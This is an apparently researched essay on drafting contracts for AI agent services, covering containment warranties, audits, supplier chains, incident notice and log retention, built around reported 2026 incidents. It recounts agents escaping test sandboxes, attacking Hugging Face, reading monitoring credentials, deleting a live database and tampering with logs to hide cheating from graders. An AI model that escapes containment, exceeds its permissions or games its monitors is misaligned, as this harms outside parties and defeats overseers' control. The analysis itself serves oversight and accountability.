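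Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that AI companies give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work if it were held to the standards that accountants must meet.

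The comparison with accountants is fair, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an updated version of its earlier review of a February report, METR (2026) anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. The bigger problem for Tarnfield is METR's lack of authority, because METR owes it no duty and can't make a vendor repair anything. A contract would have to supply that authority.

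### Which new controls could become warranties

OpenAI and Anthropic announced stronger controls after July. OpenAI collected many of its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It trains frontier models offline, behind three layers of isolation, because it does not yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models in research and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

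An announcement describes what a company does now, and the company can change its mind. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so it would have a strong incentive to cut back after a few years without incidents. A warranty would make cutting back a breach of contract. The table lists illustrative promises based on some of the announced controls.

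| Announced control | Illustrative warranty | Evidence a buyer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains frontier models offline | "No model in training will be able to reach the internet." | An outside test that starts inside the environment |
| OpenAI's isolation should survive one compromised workload or service | "No single failure of a sandbox or supporting service will let a model reach the internet." | A design review and a test of each layer |
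| OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds | "Vendor will stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and immediately if the stop system fails." | A timed drill |
| OpenAI expects staff to pause activity after a serious alert | "Vendor will pause the activity unless it establishes within 30 minutes that the alert is false." | Alert and pause times |
| Anthropic checks the sandbox before each cyber evaluation | "Vendor will test for unintended internet access before each evaluation begins." | A dated log of the checks |
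| Anthropic uses a classifier to block escape attempts | "Vendor will run the classifier throughout every cyber evaluation." | Records of when it was running |

An incident in September shows how some of these promises would work. An agent that OpenAI was training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

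The promise that no model in training can reach the internet would have been false that day, even though OpenAI later described the access as limited. If the alert was of the most serious kind, a 30-minute warranty would probably have been broken too, unless staff could show that the alert was false. The 35-second stop would have made little difference because the 35 seconds are counted only from when somebody gives the order. A buyer should therefore ask for the 30-minute promise before the more impressive 35-second one.

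OpenAI's published wording would also need changes before it could serve as a warranty. OpenAI "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are "expected" to pause. Its August monitoring requirement covers training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer might assume it covers every model, so a warranty should either state that limit or remove it.

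Anthropic's simplest commitment is probably its most useful. It had relied largely on the test environment's configuration as a single layer of defense. It now recommends that evaluators confirm before every cyber evaluation that the sandbox connects only to the model itself, and says it does the same internally. That check could have caught the open connections behind most of the 2026 incidents. A vendor can also easily prove it ran the check by keeping a record for each evaluation.

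A promise that every sandbox is correctly configured would be riskier for the vendor. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations in August, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Similarly, Anthropic can promise to run the classifier, but no company can honestly promise that a classifier will recognize every escape attempt.

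Some commitments would make poor warranties. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and Anthropic is trying to remove training tasks that reward cheating. Both efforts may do more for safety than another firewall, but a buyer could not easily prove that either company had failed. OpenAI has also voluntarily promised to report misbehavior publicly within six business days, or 12 if a case needs a minor investigation. But complex cases involving third parties, which are the main concern of a containment warranty, generally go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline.

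### What public disclosures add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send detailed safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries.

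OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a response to the California law and the EU code. The framework covers models that customers use and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight, so it is only partial evidence about test environments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more directly relevant because it has a section on sandboxing in training and evaluations and another on the limitations of its safeguards.

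These documents are more reliable than ordinary marketing because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a large developer follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer redacts a document to protect trade secrets or security, it must explain the redaction as far as it can. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, so Tarnfield would need its own warranty from the vendor: "Vendor warrants that its published statements about the containment of Test Environments, listed in Annex D, are accurate on the date of this Order Form."

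Tarnfield can't count on seeing the incident reports that developers file with regulators. California exempts them from public records requests, and its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so much of what happened in 2026 might not have qualified. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's models stayed inside their test environments.

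### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause defines "audited". It relies on the controls warranty Tarnfield already wants for test environments and adds an outside check.

1. Scope: "The Review will test the controls in Annex C in Vendor's Test Environments, including those that an evaluation partner operates, and in any system that a Test Environment shares with the Agent Runtime."
2. Auditor: "An independent firm with experience in testing network isolation will conduct the Review. It must not have designed or operated a Test Environment for Vendor in the past three years."
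3. Frequency: "The firm will complete a Review every 12 months, covering the whole period since the last one, and another within 60 days after a Containment Failure in a Test Environment."
4. Summary report: "Within 30 days after each Review, Vendor will give Buyer a summary written by the firm. The summary will identify the environments and dates covered, the tests performed, every control that failed, and anything important that Vendor removed."
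5. Confidentiality: "Buyer will keep the summary confidential but may show it to its insurers, lawyers, auditors and regulators. Vendor may withhold details that would help someone cross the Boundary."

A vendor with thousands of short-lived test environments can't have an audit firm examine each one. The firm could test a sample, but it should choose the sample itself from a complete list of the environments. Anthropic's July search, for example, missed the January incident, so an auditor who relied on that search would have missed it too.

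The rule on the auditor's past work would exclude Irregular from reviewing environments it had built. It would not exclude METR, but METR might not want to do routine network testing for customers. A security testing firm would be a more natural choice for that work, and METR or a similar group would be better suited to questions about the models' behavior.

Vendors will object more to the cost of a review than to the principle. If a review cost $600,000 and the vendor split the cost among 1,000 customers, each would pay $600, or 0.05% of Tarnfield's annual fee. A separate review for Tarnfield alone would cost half that fee, so Tarnfield should accept the shared one.

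The audit firm will probably refuse to let every customer rely on its work, because it could then face claims from all of them over one mistake. Tarnfield can give up any claim against the firm if the vendor warrants that it gave the firm complete and accurate information. The clause also needs a consequence for a bad audit result, since Tarnfield may have suffered no loss. For example, it could give the vendor 30 days to repair a failed control and have the firm retest it.

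A vendor that refuses all of this should still be willing to answer this question in writing before Tarnfield signs: "Does the system description in your latest SOC 2 report include the environments where you train and evaluate models?" If the answer is no, Tarnfield should not accept the report as proof that the test environments have been audited.

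## Who answers when control of the environment is divided

Tarnfield's vendor may not operate everything it sells. One company may have trained the model, another may host the sandbox, and a third may have connected the agent to Tarnfield's accounting system. A containment warranty binds only the company that gives it, so Tarnfield needs to know which company controls each part of the boundary and whether it has a contract with that company.

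### The chain of contracts

| Contract | What the supplier controls | Can Tarnfield enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnfield and its vendor | The agent service | Yes |
| Tarnfield and a cloud platform or reseller, if it buys through one | Access to the service, and sometimes the servers | Yes, but usually only against the seller |
| Vendor and model developer, if they are different companies | The model and its updates | Normally no |
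| Vendor and sandbox host | The computers that carry out the agent's actions | Normally no |
| Model developer and evaluation partner | Test environments | Normally no |
| Tarnfield and systems integrator | The agent's settings and its connections to Tarnfield's systems | Yes |

A promise from the sandbox host to the vendor gives Tarnfield little protection unless the vendor is responsible to Tarnfield for what the host does. A clause could read: "Vendor is responsible for anyone who operates part of the Agent Runtime or a Test Environment for Vendor, as if Vendor had operated it."

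A small vendor may sign this warranty more readily than a large one but have fewer resources to back it up. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* notes that buyers have more bargaining power over small developers, but that these developers can't pass some obligations on to the large AI companies they depend on. Tarnfield could get an excellent warranty from a company that can't afford to honor it. Before signing, Tarnfield should ask which of the vendor's promises its suppliers have also made.

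Hiring an integrator creates a different gap. Mayer Brown describes a common structure in which the buyer contracts directly with the AI providers and the integrator works on their tools under those agreements. If the integrator left the agent's networking unrestricted, the vendor would treat that as Tarnfield's mistake, and Tarnfield could recover only from the integrator. Integrators prefer to present their choice of tools as a recommendation the client accepted, so the integration contract should include the integrator's own promise to connect the agent only to the systems in Annex B.

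### The open endpoint at Modal

Modal rents out computing power, including sandboxes for running untrusted code. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents used an application on Modal's servers as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that the fault was in a customer's code and that the agent had not compromised Modal's platform (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Hugging Face then revised its description of the attack to agree with his, according to Fortune (2026).

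Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had built an application to run code from anyone on the internet and put it online without a login. The agent's code ran inside that customer's container and stayed within the boundary Modal maintains around it. Axios's *Scoop* cites a source who said the application was connected to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym test that the agent was trying to solve. Modal declined to comment on the connection. If the source is right, the customer knew a good deal about cyberattacks and still left the application open.

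An isolation warranty from Modal probably would not have covered any of this. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) warrants that the service will do what its documentation describes. The documentation describes sandboxes that keep a customer's code away from the host computer and other customers' work, and according to Modal, they did. Modal's *Networking and security* also explains that a sandbox can connect to any public internet address by default, so a sandbox that let the agent reach Hugging Face was working as documented.

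| Illustrative promise from the host | Effect on the July events |
|---|---|
| "No customer's code can reach the host computer or another customer's code." | None. Modal kept this promise. |
| "No application will accept requests without a login." | It would probably have kept the agent out, but the customer had designed the application for public use. |
| "Sandboxes will block all outbound traffic except to listed destinations." | The agent could still have run code there, but probably could not have attacked Hugging Face from it. |

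Modal offers customers settings that block applications that have no login and restrict outbound traffic. It can fairly say that the choice is theirs, since some customers need a public service. Modal now tells customers on its security page that they decide which endpoints to expose and how to authenticate them. An earlier, undated copy of the page gave customers responsibility for backups, recovery, availability and protecting their data, but did not mention endpoints. A warranty that depends on such a page should refer to a dated copy.

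Citing a security standard doesn't remove this gap. Cloud.gov, a hosting service for US government agencies, states in *Multi-Tenant Security & Customer Isolation* that its containers implement SC-7 and SC-39, two of the NIST controls in Tarnfield's Annex C, and that customers are responsible for their applications' logins. A host could therefore meet both controls while anyone could use a customer's application without logging in.

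If Tarnfield's vendor hires the host, the vendor should warrant the settings as well as the isolation. If Tarnfield hires the host itself, it has to negotiate with a company whose standard terms may be weak. Modal's agreement, for example, makes prompt correction the only remedy for a breach of warranty. The agreement also prevails over the order form, the reverse of OpenAI's ranking, so Tarnfield would need a signed amendment to the agreement to change its terms.

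Outsiders can sue a host for negligence without having a contract with it, and a customer's mistake may not protect the host. In 2024 criminals stole data that at least 165 organizations kept with the cloud company Snowflake. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that consumers argued Snowflake's clients could have prevented the theft by using multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. A federal judge in Montana nevertheless let negligence claims proceed against Snowflake as well as its clients Ticketmaster and LendingTree, according to Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025). Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024) describes a similar early ruling against the file-transfer company Accellion. Neither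 ruling decided who was liable. Both cases involved consumers whose data was stolen, and a company attacked from a host's computers might find it harder to show that the host owed it a duty of care.

### What a flow-down clause must specify

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose its own obligations on its subcontractors. Unlike the government's clause, Tarnfield's should cover hosts and evaluation partners even if they hold none of Tarnfield's data. It also has to be more specific than "Vendor will impose equivalent obligations."

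In the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Anthropic had meant the tests to run offline. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet access as unintentional, but argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. Two companies with those views could both sign a promise of "appropriate isolation" and expect different things from it.

Irregular and Anthropic also describe the models' instructions with different emphasis. Irregular says the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where to look. Both can be true, but a model that couldn't reach the listed address had not been told to stop looking.

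After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Irregular announced its own changes. The table lists illustrative contract terms based on some of these measures.

| Subject | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Connection | "The environment will connect only to the model's own interface. The keys for that interface will stay outside the environment." |
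| Scope | "The model's instructions will list the permitted targets and actions, and will tell it not to access the internet." |
| Solvable task | "Partner will confirm before the evaluation that the target is online and that the task has a solution." |
| Names | "Partner will check before each run that no fictional company shares its name with a real website." |
| Monitoring | "A monitor that knows the permitted scope will end any run that goes outside it and alert a person." |
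| Records | "Partner will give Vendor the logs and transcripts of any run that Vendor asks to see." |
| Further subcontractors | "Partner will impose these terms on anyone who operates part of the environment." |

The wording on scope reflects a change in Anthropic's advice, which is now to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, when a claim of no access would be false.

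One mistake can expose several customers. Irregular traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's July announcement to a single test scenario that some of its customers shared. A check required by a flow-down clause in any one of their contracts might have uncovered the problem for all of them, if someone had carried it out.

### Who checks the connection

Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have done more to validate the internet connections. When either company can check them and the contract doesn't say which one must, each may assume that the other has done it. The contract should therefore make one of them responsible for the check.

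For Tarnfield, that should be the vendor, because Tarnfield has a contract with the vendor and the evaluation partner would otherwise be checking its own work. The partner's engineers can still run the test, as long as the vendor has to approve the result. A suitable clause is: "Before each evaluation, and after any change to the environment, Vendor will try to reach the internet from inside it. The evaluation will not start until a named Vendor employee has recorded that every attempt failed."

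An evaluation partner can check isolation before a run by trying to contact an outside address. This takes seconds, and software can refuse to start a run that fails the check. The check should therefore fit even a tight schedule, such as the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular says it usually has to finish a set of tests involving thousands of simulations. Under its strict setting, METR's evaluation tool similarly refuses to load a task that opens its own outbound access, according to METR's *Sandbox network isolation*. The tool uses a looser setting unless the operator or the user chooses the strict one, so the contract should name both the tool and the setting.

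Checking afterward is much harder. By Irregular's count, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks the model is supposed to make, so an attack on a real company is difficult to spot.

When an evaluation needs the internet, the vendor's employee should confirm that the model can reach only the approved destinations or, if the whole internet has to be open, that the monitor can stop a run.

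Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right position for a vendor to take with its customers, but Anthropic was describing how it reviews failures, not accepting legal liability. To get the same result in a contract, Tarnfield would need the vendor to promise to answer for its suppliers.

### When the vendor blames the buyer's settings

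Vendors usually exclude failures that the buyer causes, which is reasonable. If Tarnfield switches its agent to unrestricted networking, the vendor shouldn't have to pay when the agent contacts an unlisted site. But a badly drafted exclusion can also excuse the vendor's own failures.

Suppose that in the third month a Tarnfield employee adds a courier's tracking site to the agent's allowlist without asking the named approver. In the eighth month the vendor installs its faulty update, and the agent cancels forty of a supplier's orders. Tarnfield loses $450,000, and the courier's site did not contribute to the loss.

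| Exclusion | Illustrative wording | Result for Tarnfield |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | "The containment warranty does not apply if Buyer has changed the configuration of the Agent Runtime." | No claim, because of an unrelated change five months earlier |
| Limited to cause | "Vendor is not liable for a Containment Failure to the extent Vendor shows that a change by Buyer caused it." | A claim for the $450,000, subject to the cap and other limits on liability |

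The words "to the extent" also let the parties divide a loss. If the agent had booked $20,000 of unwanted deliveries through the courier's site that night, Tarnfield would bear that amount and could still claim the rest of the loss.

Modal's agreement contains both approaches. Its service warranty applies when the customer uses the service in accordance with the agreement and the documentation. This condition doesn't depend on whether a departure from them caused the problem. Its indemnity for intellectual property claims excludes claims only "to the extent arising from" causes such as combining the service with other products. A buyer that asks for "to the extent" wording in a containment warranty is therefore asking for a familiar kind of exclusion.

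The words "Vendor shows" matter because causation is hard to prove with agents. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* points out that a customer normally has to prove that the supplier's breach made the agent act as it did, even though an AI system may not behave the same way twice. With an outcome warranty on network traffic, Tarnfield doesn't have to explain the agent's choices, but it would lose much of that advantage if it had to prove that its own settings were harmless. Mayer Brown suggests that integrators who blame a client's failure should give prompt notice, limit the effects where reasonable, and complete a root-cause analysis before they get any relief. Tarnfield could ask its vendor to do the same.

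The exclusion should also cover only changes Tarnfield makes. E2B's sandboxes, like Modal's, have open outbound access by default, according to *Internet access*. A developer who rents a bare sandbox can reasonably be expected to set the limits, but Tarnfield is buying a finished agent service. If "misconfiguration" included leaving the vendor's settings alone, the vendor could supply an open network and blame Tarnfield for not closing it. Adding this sentence prevents that: "A setting that Buyer has left as Vendor supplied it is not a change by Buyer."

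Some terms go further than an exclusion. According to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, the agentic AI terms of Splunk, a data analysis company, appear to make customers indemnify Splunk for claims arising from misconfiguration. Under a term like that, Tarnfield could lose its own claim and also have to cover the supplier's claim against the vendor. Any indemnity Tarnfield gives should therefore also be limited to changes that caused the failure.

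### How much of the environment can a buyer control?

Lee and Ramsden, of the law firm Jones Walker, argue that most of the risk lies in the part of the environment the buyer controls. They attribute OpenAI's failure in July to the environment, and write that "the environment is exactly what a disciplined business controls". They say a business can largely protect itself by keeping safeguards on, limiting access and monitoring its agents, but concede that this reduces the possible damage without eliminating it.

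This is good advice about Tarnfield's accounting system, where Tarnfield decides what the agent's login can do. It works less well for a vendor-hosted runtime, where Tarnfield can choose a network setting but can't repair the filter that enforces it. Tarnfield had no control over OpenAI's environment, which failed in July.

A buyer can get more control by hosting its own sandbox. The table compares the two arrangements on Anthropic's service, based on the company's set-up guide and *Security model*.

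| Part of the environment | Anthropic hosts the sandbox | Buyer hosts the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted destinations | Buyer chooses | Buyer chooses |
| Enforcement of the network limits | Anthropic | Buyer |
| Preset list of package sites | Anthropic | Buyer decides what to allow |
| Software installed in the sandbox | Anthropic's standard set, plus packages the buyer adds | Buyer, with no inspection by Anthropic |
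| Isolation between tasks inside a sandbox | Buyer can start separate sessions, each with its own sandbox | Buyer |
| The system that directs the agent | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Self-hosting therefore moves responsibility as well as control to the customer. If its own firewall failed, Tarnfield would have no claim against Anthropic for the failure, and it would still depend on Anthropic for the agent's decisions. Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run* describes a similar division for coding agents. The agent's main process stays in Cursor's cloud under every option, and the customer chooses only where the agent's actions take place.

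Tarnfield, a distributor of plumbing parts, is unlikely to run a sandbox better than an AI company. It would probably do better to leave the hosting to the vendor and accept responsibility for the destinations and permissions it chooses. The vendor would then be responsible for whether those choices take effect.

### Tools and permissions as controlled configuration

Giving an agent a new tool or a more powerful login can make it more dangerous even if its sandbox stays the same. Lander & Rogers describe a case from April 2026 in which an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses. According to PocketOS's founder, nobody had asked for or approved the deletion. The company had to rebuild from a three-month-old copy and from its clients' emails and calendars.

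Lander & Rogers propose treating the list of an agent's tools and permissions as a controlled configuration. Companies already manage firewall rules this way, by keeping an approved version, recording each change and requiring a named person to authorize it. The contract would require written approval, ideally from someone such as the head of information security, before an agent could use another database or tool. If the vendor can add abilities remotely, it would have to give notice first, get consent for changes above an agreed threshold, and reverse any change it made without approval.

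Tarnfield's Annex B already lists the permitted systems, uses and credentials, so it can serve as the approved version. An illustrative clause extends the approval rule for new destinations to tools and permissions:

1. "Annex B lists every tool, credential and permitted action of the agent."
2. "Neither party will add to the list without written approval from Buyer's named approver. Vendor will give 14 days' notice of any addition it proposes."
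3. "If Vendor makes an addition without approval, it will reverse the addition within four hours of discovering it and tell Buyer what the agent did in the meantime."
4. "Either party may remove a tool or permission immediately."

A vendor that updates its service every week will resist asking thousands of customers for consent. The threshold can resolve most of this objection by requiring approval for a tool that can send email but not for a faster PDF reader with the same access. The vendor could also release new tools switched off, so that a customer who doesn't respond keeps the old configuration.

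Brief changes to the settings also have to count. Modal lets a customer change a running sandbox's network limits without restarting it, so an agent can have wide access while it installs software and narrow access afterward. This is sensible, but an approval process that checks the settings only once each morning would miss an hour of open access overnight.

The proposal has limits. Reversing a change would not restore the supplier's forty orders or PocketOS's database. A list of tools also won't show that a new model has become better at misusing the tools it already has. Lander & Rogers recognize this risk, warning that an agent's abilities can grow without a change to its code. They recommend listing prohibited actions, such as deleting data or altering audit logs, and testing before acceptance that the agent refuses them. For Tarnfield, a login that cannot delete anything would be more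 reliable than an agent that usually refuses to.

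## Notice, logs and proof of a containment failure

A containment warranty is of little use if only the vendor can see the breach. When Tarnfield's agent gets into a supplier's ordering system and cancels forty orders, Tarnfield's accounting system shows only that the agent read some invoices and left its usual list. The vendor holds the record of everything else the agent contacted. Tarnfield will probably hear about the cancellations from the supplier, and it will need the vendor's record to prove how the agent got into the supplier's system.

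US law does little to close this gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad legal rule requires AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it assigned an official to design a process for reporting them to the government. Tarnfield wouldn't necessarily see those reports.

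A duty that depends on harm would also miss some containment failures. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Under Tarnfield's definition this would still be a containment failure, because any contact outside the boundary is enough.

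### What starts the clock

Kohel's 24-to-48-hour notice clause would apply when a vendor detects a containment failure, a network escape or the misuse of credentials "involving model deployments". The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so a vendor could argue that no deployment had failed. Replacing "model deployments" with "any agent or model" would be safer.

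"Detects" also needs a definition. The clock could start at any of four moments:

- occurrence, when an agent or model contacts a system outside the boundary;
- reasonable suspicion, when the vendor has facts that point to such contact;
- detection, when the vendor knows the contact happened;
- confirmed cause, when the vendor has worked out how it happened.

The table applies a 48-hour deadline to the dates OpenAI and Anthropic have published. It assumes that the clause covers test environments and that anyone working on those environments can start the 48-hour period.

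| Event | Occurrence | Reasonable suspicion | Detection | Confirmed cause | Actual public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents first reach the internet, May 26 | May 28 | About the end of May | About the end of May | Unclear; August 28 at the latest | August 26 |
| OpenAI: agents take over the package service, June 26 | June 28 | June 29 | June 29 | About July 8 | August 26 |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face, from July 11 | July 13 | July 21 | July 22 | July 23 to August 28 | July 21 |
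| Anthropic: first three cases, from April | April for the earliest | July 25 | July 26 | August 1, or September 11 on the revised diagnosis | July 30 |
| Anthropic: fourth case, January | January | August | August | September 11 at the latest | September 9 |

An occurrence trigger would have required Anthropic to report in April something that nobody there knew until July. The vendor would effectively be promising to detect every failure within two days. Few vendors would agree to that, and Tarnfield doesn't need it, because an outcome warranty already makes the vendor liable for the contact itself.

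For a buyer, the worst trigger for notice is a confirmed cause, because a vendor could honestly say for months that it was still investigating. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible for the break-in, but it did not publish a full explanation until August 26. Anthropic gave one diagnosis in July and another in September.

The dates for suspicion and detection are at most a day apart, because both companies moved quickly once they took a warning seriously. The choice between the two terms would have mattered more on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and let the run continue. A vendor in that position could argue that its staff had seen odd network traffic without "detecting" a containment failure, but it would find it harder to argue that they had no reason to suspect one.

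New York's RAISE Act combines the two triggers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident, in the text CounselStack reproduces. Under both laws, developers report to state offices. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to O'Melveny.

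Requiring notice on suspicion will produce false alarms. If a vendor wrote to 1,000 customers about every strange connection, the customers would soon stop reading the notices. Tarnfield could accept notice on suspicion for the agent runtime and only on detection for test environments. An early warning about the runtime lets Tarnfield switch off the agent and change its passwords, but Tarnfield can usually do nothing about a test environment.

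A notice in May would therefore have been of little direct use to a customer like Tarnfield. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to send it, and that decision might have brought the problem to senior staff six weeks before the break-in.

The clause should also specify 48 consecutive hours, because a vendor might read "48 hours" as two business days. Anthropic first suspected a problem on a Thursday and notified the affected organizations the following Monday. Under either knowledge-based trigger, the deadline would have fallen on the weekend.

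### Whose knowledge counts

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Under a notice clause, missing a sign and failing to act on it have different consequences, because a vendor can report a sign only if at least one of its teams has seen it.

One team at OpenAI saw agents online in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood what that meant for containment. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in its technical report, published the same day, only that they "could have". The summary's wording would be more useful to a customer's lawyer.

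A notice clause that says "Vendor detects" can be read in three ways, depending on whose knowledge counts. If anyone's knowledge counts, notice of the first internet access was due around the end of May. If only the on-call security staff count, it was due on June 29. If only the leaders of the incident response count, it was probably due around July 22, more than a week after the agents had finished with Hugging Face.

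Tarnfield's definition for knowledge qualifiers covers what anyone working on the environment knows "or would learn from a reasonable check". The second half works badly for a deadline, since nobody can say on which day a reasonable check would have found the problem. But without it, a vendor that looks less will owe fewer notices. Anthropic admits that before July it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The notice clause should therefore include a duty to look. Illustrative wording:

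1. "Vendor will notify Buyer within 48 consecutive hours after it knows facts that would lead a reasonable engineer to suspect a Containment Failure in the Agent Runtime, or after it detects one in a Test Environment."
2. "Vendor knows what anyone who operates, monitors or tests the environment for Vendor knows, including the staff of a host or evaluation partner."
3. "Vendor knows of an automated alert when the system issues it, whether or not anyone has read it."
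4. "Vendor will review all outbound traffic from each environment at least once a day."

The notice clause needs to address separately whether an agent's own reasoning counts as the vendor's knowledge. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in writing that the company it was attacking was real. If such statements counted, the notice period would often start during the attack, which is almost an occurrence trigger. The parties could agree that a transcript counts only once a person reads the relevant passage or a monitor flags it.

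Vendors will object that this lets one junior engineer start the notice period for a company of thousands. That is a reason to choose 48 hours over 24, so that the engineer has a day to reach the right team and the team a day to write the notice. OpenAI is already working on rules for when staff must escalate misbehavior and who decides on containment, restarts and notices to affected parties. A vendor with such rules should be able to meet the deadline.

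### What the first notice should contain

Two days is too short for a full explanation. In its first public notice, on July 16, Hugging Face said it was still assessing the effect on customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls this the right level of certainty for a first notice. Hugging Face added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content on July 27. It later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets involved and, on July 30, third parties.

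Tarnfield's contract can require the same stages. The first notice would identify the environment, the time of the contact if known, what the vendor has shut down, and which credentials Tarnfield should replace. The vendor would then send weekly updates, and a written report within 45 days. That deadline should be achievable, since OpenAI took 36 days to go from its first statement to its technical report on an unusually complicated incident. The clause can let the vendor delay a notice if a law enforcement agency requests it in writing.

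### The log terms

The egress clause already requires a record of every outbound connection. To prove that containment failed and that notice of it was late, Tarnfield also needs to know what the agent did and when the vendor's staff found out. The wording below is illustrative.

| Subject | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Content | "Vendor will record each agent's commands, tool calls and use of credentials, every change to the network settings, and every security alert, with the name of the person who handled it and what they decided." |
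| Retention | "Vendor will keep the records for 18 months and, after a Containment Failure, until the parties have resolved all claims." |
| Access | "Buyer may read its own agent's records at any time. After a Containment Failure, an independent examiner may read any other relevant records in confidence." |
| Alteration | "Vendor will store the records outside the environment they describe, where no agent can change them or reach the credentials that protect them." |
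| Missing records | "If Buyer has evidence of a Containment Failure and Vendor cannot produce complete records for that period, the failure is presumed unless Vendor disproves it." |

Vendors may propose to keep logs for 90 days. That would have been too short for Anthropic's January case, which the company found only in August. If logs were kept for eighteen months, Tarnfield could discover on the last day of a one-year contract that something had gone wrong on the first, and still have six months to investigate. Storing logs for one nightly invoice job costs very little. Storing complete transcripts from a research program would cost much more, given that Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million of them. For test environments, Tarnfield could accept just the network logs, which would have recorded a supposedly offline environment contacting the internet.

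The vendor must also preserve evidence before it repairs anything. OpenAI's July rebuild of its package service wiped the agents' message board, but OpenAI had already preserved the old service's storage. The timeline it later produced goes back to a file that agents wrote on April 20.

Protecting logs from alteration usually means protecting them from employees and outside hackers. Containment logs also need protection from the agents, because a log that an escaped agent can edit is poor evidence of the escape. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the grader would not notice they had cheated. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. On July 19, however, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

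Tarnfield can also get some protection against the vendor altering the log. Each night the vendor's software would calculate a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to Tarnfield. In a dispute, the examiner would recalculate the hash and compare it with Tarnfield's copy. This costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal other customers' data, but it can't show that the log was accurate when the hash was made.

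The term on missing records matters because a buyer normally has to prove its claim. Suppose the supplier's system shows that someone using Tarnfield's agent canceled forty orders at 2 a.m., but the vendor's log has a gap from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. Without the presumption, Tarnfield might be unable to show how the agent reached the supplier. The general law is of limited help because most gaps have unintentional causes, such as a full disk. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only after finding that the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them.

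The sample wording requires some evidence from Tarnfield first, because a vendor can fairly object that a gap alone proves nothing. The presumption also covers only the contact, so Tarnfield would still have to prove its loss.

### When models refuse to analyze the evidence

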